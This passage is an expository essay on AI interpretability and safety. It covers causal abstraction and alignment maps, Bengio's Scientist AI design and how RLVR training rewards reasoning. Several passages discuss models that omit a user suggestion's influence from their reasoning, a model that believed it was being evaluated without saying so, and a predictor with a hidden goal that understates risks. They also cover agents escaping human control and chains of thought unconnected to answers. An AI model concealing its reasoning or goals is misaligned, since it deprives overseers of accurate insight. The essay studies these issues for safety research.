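for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model. The two then agree about what happens and about what would have happened. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a protection against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

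The equation alone does not locate P. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two models agree under corresponding interventions, we may still not know which part of the network represents which variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, gives each variable of the simple model its own group of units and a rule for reading its value from them.

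Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes four inputs, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. The simple model has seven variables: the four inputs, the two checks and the output. The network has thirteen. Two units in its first layer have equal activations exactly when the first two inputs match, so together they correspond to the first check. Another two correspond to the second check. The four units of the next layer correspond to nothing in the simple model, because an abstraction can leave out detail.

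### Variables spread over several neurons

A network may not store P in a separate group of units. Suppose the adding network has two units, h₁ = P + 2c and h₂ = 2P − c, and outputs (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which always equals P + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the units hold 9 and 3, and on the source input (4, 5, 6) they hold 21 and 12. Transplanting only the first unit gives 13.2, only the second gives 7.8, and both give 15. None of these is the expected 12, so a search over which neurons to transplant would fail.

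But we can recover P as (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 and c as (2h₁ − h₂)/5. If we convert both runs to these new coordinates, combine the source's P = 9 with the base's c = 3, and convert back, the units hold 15 and 15 and the network outputs 12. The hypothesis was right, but P is stored in a combination of the two units rather than in either one alone.

Such a conversion is an alignment map. It has to be reversible, so that each altered set of coordinates can be converted back into a single set of activations. Geiger and colleagues find one with a method called distributed alignment search. Researchers decide in advance how many coordinates to reserve for P, then train the map until transplants produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure interchange accuracy on pairs they did not use for training. The original method allows only rotations,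 so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. This follows the linear representation hypothesis that a network encodes information along directions in the space of its activations.

### When the alignment does the work

The training looks for whatever map makes the hypothesis succeed, so a high score could reflect the map instead of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. Their theorem makes some further assumptions, which they consider realistic:

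- The possible inputs could in principle be listed one by one, as all texts can.
- Each layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- Each layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which it computes them.

These assumptions show roughly why the result holds. If a layer's state identifies the input, the map can calculate P from it, even if the network never does. And if some state leads to the answer 12, the map can select that state when the hypothesis predicts 12, so the map does the addition.

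Even with a rotation, a perfect score can fail to show which hypothesis is right. Suppose a layer only stores a, b and c, and an output unit then adds all three in one step. We can describe the layer by a + b, a − b and c, which is a rotation apart from a change of scale. If a − b is −1 and c is 3 in the base run, replacing a + b with 9 makes a = 4 and b = 5, and the output is 12. The same method works for b + c and for a + c. Three hypotheses about which pair the network adds first would therefore all score 100%, although the network adds all three numbers at once.

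Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The output depends on a and b only through their sum, so all three models correctly predict what happens when that sum changes. But someone who took one of them as a description of the steps the network carried out would be misled.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that the problem also occurs in practice. One experiment used a trained three-layer network that compares pairs of inputs, much like the example with thirteen variables. With linear maps, accuracy dropped in the third layer, which suggested that the result of the comparison was harder to find there. The drop disappeared with flexible maps, so the apparent finding about location had depended on the choice of map. A flexible map also scored over 80% on a version of the network with random weights. But the hypothesis that the network copies its first input and then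 computes the answer directly stayed near 50% even with a flexible map, probably because the map was not powerful enough.

A second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Flexible alignments reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so such a score is not evidence of what a network has learned.

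### Replies to the objection

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports it. The largest Pythia model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as a good measure should. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Other researchers have found that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. The dilemma in the paper's title is that an unrestricted map can find anything, but restricting the map risks missing what the network does.

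A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear maps can also produce false findings. In its thought experiment, an English language model correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is plural. The model also has an added neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output. An alignment map can define a coordinate that mixes this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Transplanting that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man converts part of the difference in gender into a change of number. The verb can then switch from "is" to "are", as if the model based its grammar on gender.

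The researchers call this a parasite feature, and they found examples in trained models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps they used were linear but slightly more flexible than rotations. The theory allows something similar. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes its final answer in one step and copies it to the output, while a side variable that affects nothing records whether the first two inputs match. A reversible change of variables turns this circuit into the two-step model described above, so the theory needs a further rule about which translations to accept.

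Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching such questions through generalisation and prediction. A map that captures something the network uses should also work on inputs unlike those in its training, whereas a map that does the task itself may only have memorised answers. The perfect map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem is an extreme case of such overfitting, and when they trained an alignment on one set of names and tested it on others, it failed. This test is useful, but the new inputs have to differ in the right way, since flexible maps did succeed on new sentences with familiar names. A map that exploits the idle gender neuron could also generalise well, because that neuron would respond correctly to new sentences.

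*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness. For a learned alignment, it would be natural to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights and with rival algorithms. Testing random weights would have revealed the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models, and testing rival algorithms would have shown that the three hypotheses about the adding network were tied.

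After these replies, causal abstraction is still a reasonable definition, but any single accuracy score is weaker evidence. A simple model must pass the interchange test to be a faithful explanation, but how much passing the test shows depends on how freely the researchers could choose the alignment and which alternatives they ruled out.

### Tracing an influence that the model does not mention

Interventions on activations can also answer the narrower question of how one part of the prompt affected the response, without a hypothesis about the whole algorithm. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which models usually did not mention that part's influence in their written reasoning.

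The experiment used real ethical dilemmas in which readers had judged whether the author was in the wrong. Two open models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, made the same judgement. In one version of the prompt, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This made both models agree with the readers less often, and the drop was larger for DeepSeek.

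| | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the suggestion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the suggestion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Responses that acknowledged the suggestion, out of 500 | at least 4 | at least 113 |

The researchers searched for words such as "user" and "suggest" and checked the matches by hand, so they may have missed acknowledgements that were worded differently. The 500 responses also include some that the suggestion may not have affected, so a response that doesn't mention it does not necessarily leave out a cause of the answer. Still, the suggestion clearly affected the answers overall, and someone who read only Gemma's reasoning would almost never have learned of it.

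Finding where the influence acts is difficult because two responses to the same prompt already differ by chance. Im and colleagues therefore run the model on the same response twice, once after each prompt, and record the probabilities it assigns to the next token at every position. Any difference must come from the prompt. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

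Next, they train a small network, called an edit module, that adds a correction to the model's internal state at each token, halfway through the layers. The corrections are meant to make a model that has read only the plain prompt give the same probabilities as one that has also read the suggestion, and vice versa. If D is the average divergence without corrections and L is the divergence that remains with them, the recovery is 1 − L/D. A recovery of 0 means the corrections do not reduce the divergence, and 1 means a perfect match.

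For DeepSeek, the module recovered 47.8% of the difference. Training it instead to imitate the internal activations that the other prompt would have produced reduced recovery to 20.4%, even though the activations matched better. For Gemma, the imitation could push the output probabilities further from the target than they were without any correction. Two internal states can therefore be numerically close and still lead to different behaviour.

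To find out which corrections mattered, Im and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that gradually increases all the corrections from zero to full strength and adds up how much each contributes along the way. They checked the scores by removing corrections one at a time, five with high scores and five chosen at random in each response. The scores predicted the effects of removal fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The size of a correction predicted them less well, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. For a few responses they checked every token, and the correlation between scores and effects was lower.

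The important corrections were mostly on the words of the question and on filler tokens (line breaks, indentation and punctuation), rather than on words such as "analyze", where one might expect the reasoning to happen. The module might have created a route that the original model does not use, a concern that also applies to alignment maps. The researchers therefore removed the module and patched the original model's activations, replacing those at the question and filler tokens with those from the other prompt.

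This recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. The different patches recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. Filler tokens mattered more in Gemma, where patching them alone recovered 11.4%, and the question mattered more in DeepSeek, where patching it alone recovered 11.3%. In one Gemma example, removing the suggestion's influence in this way made the model more likely to write that it would "determine" whether the author was wrong, and less likely to write "choose".

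The patching result is good evidence that the suggestion acts partly through these tokens, because it involves only activations that the model itself produced. Im and colleagues call this part substantial, but more than 80% of the difference remains unexplained. The experiment also covers only one suggestion and one kind of question. It shows some of the places the influence passes through but not what the model computes there, so it does not provide a causal abstraction. Im and colleagues also acknowledge a test in which tools that read activations did not improve predictions of a model's behaviour over those based on its chain of thought alone.

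### Giving up on a complete account

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these work together. In December 2026 the team announced that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that it now favours research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

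Despite this change, researchers are still interested in models' internal workings. Lindsey argues that these workings matter more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers can make progress on questions about particular cases like these without a causal model of the entire network.

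The team finds translating activations into ordinary language a promising method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions helped reveal occasions when the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

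These descriptions are weaker explanations than a causal abstraction. They report what an activation seems to contain, which may differ from what the model later uses, and the training does not directly reward faithfulness. Im and colleagues' results also show that a close reconstruction of an activation does not guarantee the same behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check their main findings by independent methods.

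Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). But some researchers have become more optimistic about understanding networks directly. Many had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they lack the space to keep them separate. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames such cases mainly on flaws in that model's design and on weak tools. Ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily understandable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%, with no change in the model's size or training data.

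Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now has a working hypothesis that researchers can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, the non-uniqueness problem would be less serious, because researchers could transplant the activations of individual neurons and would have less need for a trained alignment map. They would still have to condense an enormous number of neurons into a causal model that a person can follow.

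## Scientist AI: a predictor that states the hypotheses behind its answers

Causal abstraction is meant to explain an existing network, whereas Scientist AI would learn from the start to state its hypotheses about the world in sentences and calculate its answers from those hypotheses.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out the plan, without equations, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). They were mainly concerned with safety. They argued that AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, could escape human control, and that a system built only to explain what it observes would be safer. In the original design, a world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Each answer would come with a short explanation, and a person or another AI system could question every step of it, as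 scientists do in peer review.

Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build the system. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk he gave later in 2025, described a way to rewrite the training data so that claims stay separate from facts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then formalized the design mathematically. It now consists of a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements, and an Explainer, which suggests statements worth considering. The causal model of the world is mostly implicit in the Predictor. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), which calls the two parts the estimator and the generator, their interaction puts the relevant parts of that model into words.

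### Keeping "A said X" apart from "X is true"

A language model trained to predict text learns what people write, including their mistakes, lies and sales talk. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but a step called contextualization would first turn each source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records which source said what, where and when.

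Suppose an inspector wrote that a bridge cable is corroded. The record "the inspector wrote that the cable is corroded" is true even if the cable is sound. The system treats the claim itself, "the cable is corroded", as a latent variable, one it does not observe and has to infer.

For example, suppose a quarter of such cables are corroded, and this inspector reports corrosion on 70% of the corroded cables and 10% of the sound ones. Correct reports then cover 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5% of all cables, and false alarms cover 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5%. The probability that a cable with such a report is corroded is 17.5/(17.5 + 7.5) = 0.7. The record keeps the source because this probability depends on it. If the inspector also sold replacement cables, and reported corrosion on 90% of the corroded ones and 60% of the sound ones, the same sentence would imply a probability of only one third.

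Repeating a claim does not make it more likely to be true unless the repetition is new evidence. If a second, equally reliable inspector examined the cable independently and also reported corrosion, the probability of corrosion would rise to about 0.94. If the second inspector only copied the first report, the probability would stay at 0.7. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model that treats text as fact would learn that the Earth is flat, while a model trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who say so.

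During training, whenever a record states that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the hypotheses that might explain the record. The Predictor must then give that hypothesis a probability, so it gets practice with factual statements even on subjects such as people's motives, where the data consist almost entirely of claims. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the system still could not learn without some verified facts, because it learns from them how statements about the world differ in form from reports of what people said. Computer programs and their outputs are the most important source of such facts, and formally checked proofs are another.

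Bengio and colleagues assume that hypotheses about the world will usually explain the data better than hypotheses about what people say. For example, one corroded cable can explain an inspector's report, a repair order and a photo caption. Without the hypothesis that the cable is corroded, a model would need a separate explanation for each. The assumption seems plausible for cables, but it has to hold for every subject people would want to question the system about.

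### From hypotheses to a probability

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves given some initial assumptions and all the data. For a statement y in a context x it is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the contextualized dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any data. The prior covers an enormous range of structural causal models in the form of computer programs, and is meant to favour shorter ones. Models that predict the data well gain weight, and the ideal answer to a question is the average of all the models' answers by weight. Nobody can calculate this average, so a neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate it.

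Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and not on the effects those answers might have. An honest answer can still be wrong. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives 0.05 as a possible output for the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

The Predictor can answer at once, or it can use the Explainer. For the question of whether the cable will fail this year, the second method takes four steps:

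1. The Explainer proposes "the cable is corroded" as a relevant statement.
2. The Predictor supplies three probabilities: 0.7 that the cable is corroded, 0.2 that it will fail if it is corroded, and 0.01 that it will fail if it is not.
3. The system averages over the two possibilities: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.143.
4. It returns 0.143, and can return the statement too, as what Bengio and colleagues call an explanation trace.

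The average is easy to calculate exactly when there is only one statement. Twenty statements have over a million combinations of true and false, so the system draws combinations at random according to the Predictor's probabilities and averages the results. In the cable example, a thousand draws would usually give an estimate within 0.006 of the exact figure. The extra work can also improve the answer. Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's statements to the sketch of a proof, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than we would have without it.

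The statement about corrosion explains the estimate because the system used it in the calculation. If the probability of corrosion were 0, the estimate would be 0.01, and if it were 1, the estimate would be 0.2. The statement also supports the estimate, because corrosion makes the cable more likely to fail and an engineer can check for it. If a test finds no corrosion, the estimate should fall to 0.01.

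But the statement explains the estimate only if the system averages over it. If the Predictor answers 0.143 directly and the Explainer adds the statement about corrosion afterwards, the statement still supports the number but may not have helped produce it. The 2026 paper uses the same notation for both kinds of answer, so a user would need to know which kind they have.

Averaging also does not guarantee that the Explainer has picked a good statement. If the Predictor's probabilities are perfectly consistent, averaging over any statement gives the same number. Even "a coin in Paris landed heads" gives 0.5 × 0.143 + 0.5 × 0.143 = 0.143. Corrosion is the better explanation because the estimate depends on whether the cable is corroded, but the averaged result is the same for both statements. The value of the explanation therefore depends on how well the Explainer has learned to propose relevant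 statements. Any factor it leaves out, such as heavy traffic on the bridge, is included in the 0.2 and the 0.01 without being stated.

### What the training scores

A reasoning model might also mention the corrosion in its chain of thought before it estimates the risk. The main difference is that reasoning models are usually trained with rewards for correct final answers, which reinforce whatever text came before a correct answer, whether or not the answer depended on it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a chain of thought can be nonsense that people believe and that tends to pass the tests in training, because it doesn't have to break down into separate arguments like a proof.

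Suppose training rewards correct yes-or-no answers about whether cables like this one will fail. "No" is correct 85.7% of the time, so a system gets the most reward by always answering no. The reward is the same whether its reasoning mentions the corrosion or denies it.

Scientist AI would instead get a score for its probabilities. Bengio and colleagues require a penalty, J, that is zero only when every one of the Predictor's answers equals the ideal posterior, but they do not prescribe a formula. For cables like this one, the common logarithmic penalty averages about 0.41 if the Predictor answers 0.143 and about 0.67 if it answers 0.01, although both answers amount to "probably not".

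The objective is also meant to penalise probabilities that contradict each other. If the Predictor directly answers 0.05 but also gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.01, its answers are inconsistent, because those three numbers imply 0.143 (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01). A plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion is therefore penalised, whereas in a chain of thought it may go unpenalised.

Consistency alone would not be enough, because the numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01 are consistent with an answer of 0.029, which badly understates the risk. But to make the 0.1 fit its other estimates, the Predictor would also have to misstate how common corrosion is or how reliable the inspector is, and those numbers affect its predictions about many other records. Much of the case for trusting the explanations rests on the difficulty of making a false statement about one cable fit everything else in the data.

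The Explainer builds on a method from *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024), by Edward Hu, Bengio and others, for sampling reasoning steps in proportion to their posterior probability. Given a question x and an answer y, the method aims to draw a series of steps z with probability proportional to P(z | x) × P(y | x, z). Steps come up more often if they are plausible to begin with and make the answer likely. Suppose the system has to explain why the cable failed. Corrosion scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and a sound cable scores 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, so the system should propose corrosion about 98% of the time and a sound cable about 2%. Training that simply maximised the score would lead it to propose corrosion every time and never mention the alternative. Scientist AI also separates two tasks, with the Explainer choosing the statements and the Predictor deciding how probable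 they are.

### Why the training ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues also rule out any training signal that depends on the effects of the system's answers, a requirement they call consequence invariance. Training a model to please people rewards convincing explanations, even if they are false.

Rewarding accurate forecasts after release would cause a different problem. Bengio points out in the interview that such a system could gain by making the world easier to predict, or by misleading people into giving it more computing power. For example, a false alarm about the bridge might lead the city to demolish it, making forecasts about its cables very easy. Scientist AI would therefore learn only from a fixed set of past records. Later events could be added to the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

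The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, because its training treats the release of an answer as an intervention, in the sense of Pearl's do-operator. This matters when a forecast changes what people do. Suppose the engineers will replace the cable if the forecast is above 0.1, and replacing it would lower the risk to 0.01. Then no forecast would match the risk that results from releasing it. A forecast of 0.143 would be too high because the engineers would replace the cable, and a forecast of 0.01 would be too low because they would leave it in place.

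For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the software around the Predictor could release the number that comes closest to matching its own effects. Here that number is 0.1, just low enough for the engineers to leave the cable alone. The design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much compared with saying nothing. But saying nothing would also leave the cable in place, so releasing 0.1 would add no risk and the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. The engineers would do better to ask how likely the cable is to fail if they do not replace it, which has a clear answer of 0.143.

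### Whether the statements mean what they appear to mean

The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The line between facts and claims is also not yet clear. LawZero's explainer lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, while the paper treats scientific theories that people have communicated as communication acts. How a statement is classified affects the answers. For example, if the software recorded the inspector's report as a fact rather than a claim, it would set the probability of corrosion to 1, and the estimated risk would rise from 0.143 to 0.2.

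Bengio and colleagues reply that the software should treat a source as a communication act when in doubt, and that data quality checks can catch suspicious records. Bengio also expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. This expectation is reasonable if the errors are scattered, but less so if the software makes the same mistake about a whole class of sources, such as official reports.

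Moral and political claims raise a related problem, since philosophers disagree about whether a sentence such as "the lender's threshold is unfair" can be true or false. Recording who said the sentence avoids this dispute, because everyone can agree that the person said it. Bengio and colleagues accept that their accuracy argument applies only to claims that have a definite truth value.

A deeper worry is that "the cable is corroded" might come to mean something else inside the system, such as "an inspector would call this cable corroded". In the example, 25% of cables are corroded and inspectors report corrosion on 25% of cables, so a check of overall rates would not reveal the change. It would show up only in individual cases, such as the cable with the report, where the probability would be close to 1 instead of 0.7.

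Asked by an audience member at his 2025 talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning and said it could not be completely ruled out. The 2026 paper argues that the surrounding data will prevent the drift. The same words appear in measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and a wrong interpretation should fit some of these badly. The paper treats this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing the system's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what someone said.

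### What the accuracy results establish

The accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit. The most useful one concerns false confidence. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails on a question if it answers above 0.95 when the ideal posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the ideal posterior is above 0.1. The correct answer for the cable is 0.143, so an answer of 0.03 would count as a failure, but 0.06 would not, although it is less than half the correct value.

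Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such failures shrinks to zero as training continues. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will ask. It therefore shows what follows from convergence, but not whether training would achieve it or how much computation that would take. Failures could also remain on rare questions, which may include the most important ones.

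Even perfect convergence would only produce the best answer the data allow. If inspectors never examine the cables hardest to reach, their reports may be misleading about those cables, and the posterior could be wrong about them too.

Bengio and colleagues reply that guarantees of this kind are standard in learning theory, and that users can allow for errors with safety margins. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.03, engineers who want to act at a true risk of 0.1 should act once the estimate reaches 0.07. This requires a reliable bound on the error. Bengio plans for the system to learn to estimate its own error and attach a confidence interval to each answer. Users can then ask a question with a definite answer even about an uncertain event. The cable may or may not fail, but the statement "the posterior probability of failure is between 0.1 and 0.2" is either true or false, so in principle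 the system can work out which.

### Knowledge that stays out of the sentences

A network might use information that does not appear in its written output. For instance, the Predictor might have learned that a certain pattern of vibrations often comes before a failure, although no ordinary phrase describes the pattern. In AI safety, the problem of extracting such information is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021.

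Bengio's main reply is that the system may withhold what it knows but will not lie. Given enough data and computation, its confident answers should be reliable, even if it sometimes answers "unknown" when it could have given a more informative answer. That would be enough for a guardrail, because people can refuse any action that the system does not confidently rate as safe. It is less satisfactory for explanation, because a refused loan applicant needs the actual reason, and knowing that the stated reasons are true helps little if that one is withheld.

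Fornasiere and colleagues expect the design to limit the problem because predictions must pass through causal hypotheses that people can read. But the 2026 design also allows the Predictor to answer directly, without having to use the hypotheses. Even when the system uses them, a neural network supplies the 0.2 and the 0.01. An engineer could ask for further hypotheses behind the 0.2, but the network would supply their numbers too. Explaining those numbers would still require research into the network's internal computation.

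A hidden goal would be more dangerous than a hidden pattern. In principle, a Predictor could explain itself well on most subjects while understating certain risks. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a system, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and the training never rewards them. Their main theorem states that, at any point in training,

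probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Networks with random weights already differ in how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among such networks at any one level of error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

They use the example of a mental-health chatbot supervised by the Predictor to illustrate why R should be tiny. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

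The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a Predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery in general could make most of the 10,000 errors for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in the paper's appendix, and note that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if the harmful errors had little effect on the training objective. In practice, neither R nor C can be calculated directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, accurately describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee.

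### Learning causes without acting

The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset and runs no experiments of its own, so it may be unable to tell which of several causal models is correct. In the cable example, corrosion might weaken the metal, or age might both weaken and corrode the cable while the corrosion itself does no harm. Both models could produce the same values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.01.

The two hypotheses predict different risks if the engineers remove the corrosion. The risk would drop to 0.01 if corrosion weakens the metal, but stay at 0.143 if age is responsible. If the data support both hypotheses equally, the posterior answer is the average, about 0.077, which is wrong in either case. The stated hypotheses are more useful here than the number, because an engineer who sees only 0.077 might conclude that cleaning the cable cuts the risk by about half. An engineer who sees both hypotheses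 knows that cleaning may not reduce the risk at all and that the cable's age is worth checking.

Bengio and colleagues require the data to be informative about causes, but their definition of "informative" does not solve this problem. Under that definition, as the dataset grows, it must provide as much information about the true causal model as all the observable variables together could. If those variables cannot separate the effect of corrosion from that of age, the data can meet the requirement and still not separate the two effects.

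Bengio gives two replies in the interview. First, the training data can include records of what other people and machines did and what happened next, so the system can learn from interventions without making any. The scientific literature reports many such interventions. Second, a good Predictor can estimate how much a proposed experiment would reduce its uncertainty. An engineer could then clean a random half of the corroded cables and compare failure rates, and the results would be added to the data for the next training run. A separate AI agent could also choose and run experiments under the guardrail's supervision.

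These replies answer the objection for questions that someone can settle by experiment. They concede part of it, because somebody still has to act, even if the Predictor does not. Where experiments are hard to arrange, as with the effect of a pay rise on savings, Scientist AI would face the same limits as any other method of causal discovery. Its advantage would be that it is supposed to report the remaining uncertainty instead of choosing one causal model.

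### Plans and early results

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. In the interview, which took place before the paper's release, Bengio described two kinds of prototype. LawZero could train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It could also take a larger existing language model and continue its training with the new objective and contextualized data. The second option is cheaper and should produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply because they require training from scratch.

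Bengio said an early finding from this work was that most open-weight models lose some of their benchmark performance after even slight further training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. LawZero would use such models for comparison, so this loss makes it harder to tell whether the new objective itself reduces a model's abilities.

An experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests existing language models rather than a Scientist AI. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect and locate artificial disturbances in their own activations, often with perfect accuracy. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components at scale. That November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as in development.

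The comparisons that Bengio describes would measure honesty and capability. Researchers could also test the explanations by asking the Predictor for a direct answer about the cable twice, adding "the cable is not corroded" to the context the second time. If the answer stayed near 0.143 instead of falling towards 0.01, corrosion was not the reason for the first answer, even if the Explainer had proposed it.

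## How reasoning models are trained, and the case for reading their reasoning as explanation

Reasoning models already write out steps in ordinary language before they answer, which is part of what Scientist AI is meant to do. Whether those steps explain the answer depends partly on how developers train the models.

### Training in stages

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In doing so, it learns facts and the ways people set out arguments and calculations. Developers then fine-tune the network on worked solutions, so that it learns to follow a question with a series of steps and an answer. The network is still predicting the next token at this stage, and it is imitating solutions that somebody else wrote.

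Next comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own solutions to questions whose answers a program can check, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. The reward can be very simple. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models to calculate probabilities from a description of a causal graph, with the reward

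r = 0.8 × (score for the answer) + 0.2 × (score for the format).

A correct answer in the right format scored 1, a wrong answer in the right format scored 0.2, and a response with no readable answer scored 0. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score.

Many developers turn rewards into training updates with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each response gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

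advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

For the earlier example of 17 × 24, the reward could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Four responses might turn out as follows.

| How the model reached its answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| It worked out 340 + 68 in writing and got 408 | 1 | +1 |
| It had memorised 408 and wrote 340 + 68 to go with it | 1 | +1 |
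| It wrote 340 correctly, then 17 × 4 = 58, and got 398 | 0 | −1 |
| It guessed 418 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes every token more likely in the responses with positive advantages and less likely in the others. The correct step "17 × 20 = 340" therefore becomes less likely in the third response and more likely in the first. Over many questions, the increases for correct steps outweigh the decreases, because correct steps occur more often in responses with correct answers.

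Advantages also depend on how hard the question is for the model. Lu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question, and if only one were correct, its advantage would be about 5.6. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

### What the reward selects for

The two correct responses to 17 × 24 receive the same reward, although only one of the answers came from the written steps. Training therefore encourages useful steps only when the model needs them to get the answer right; otherwise, the model can write almost any text and still receive the reward.

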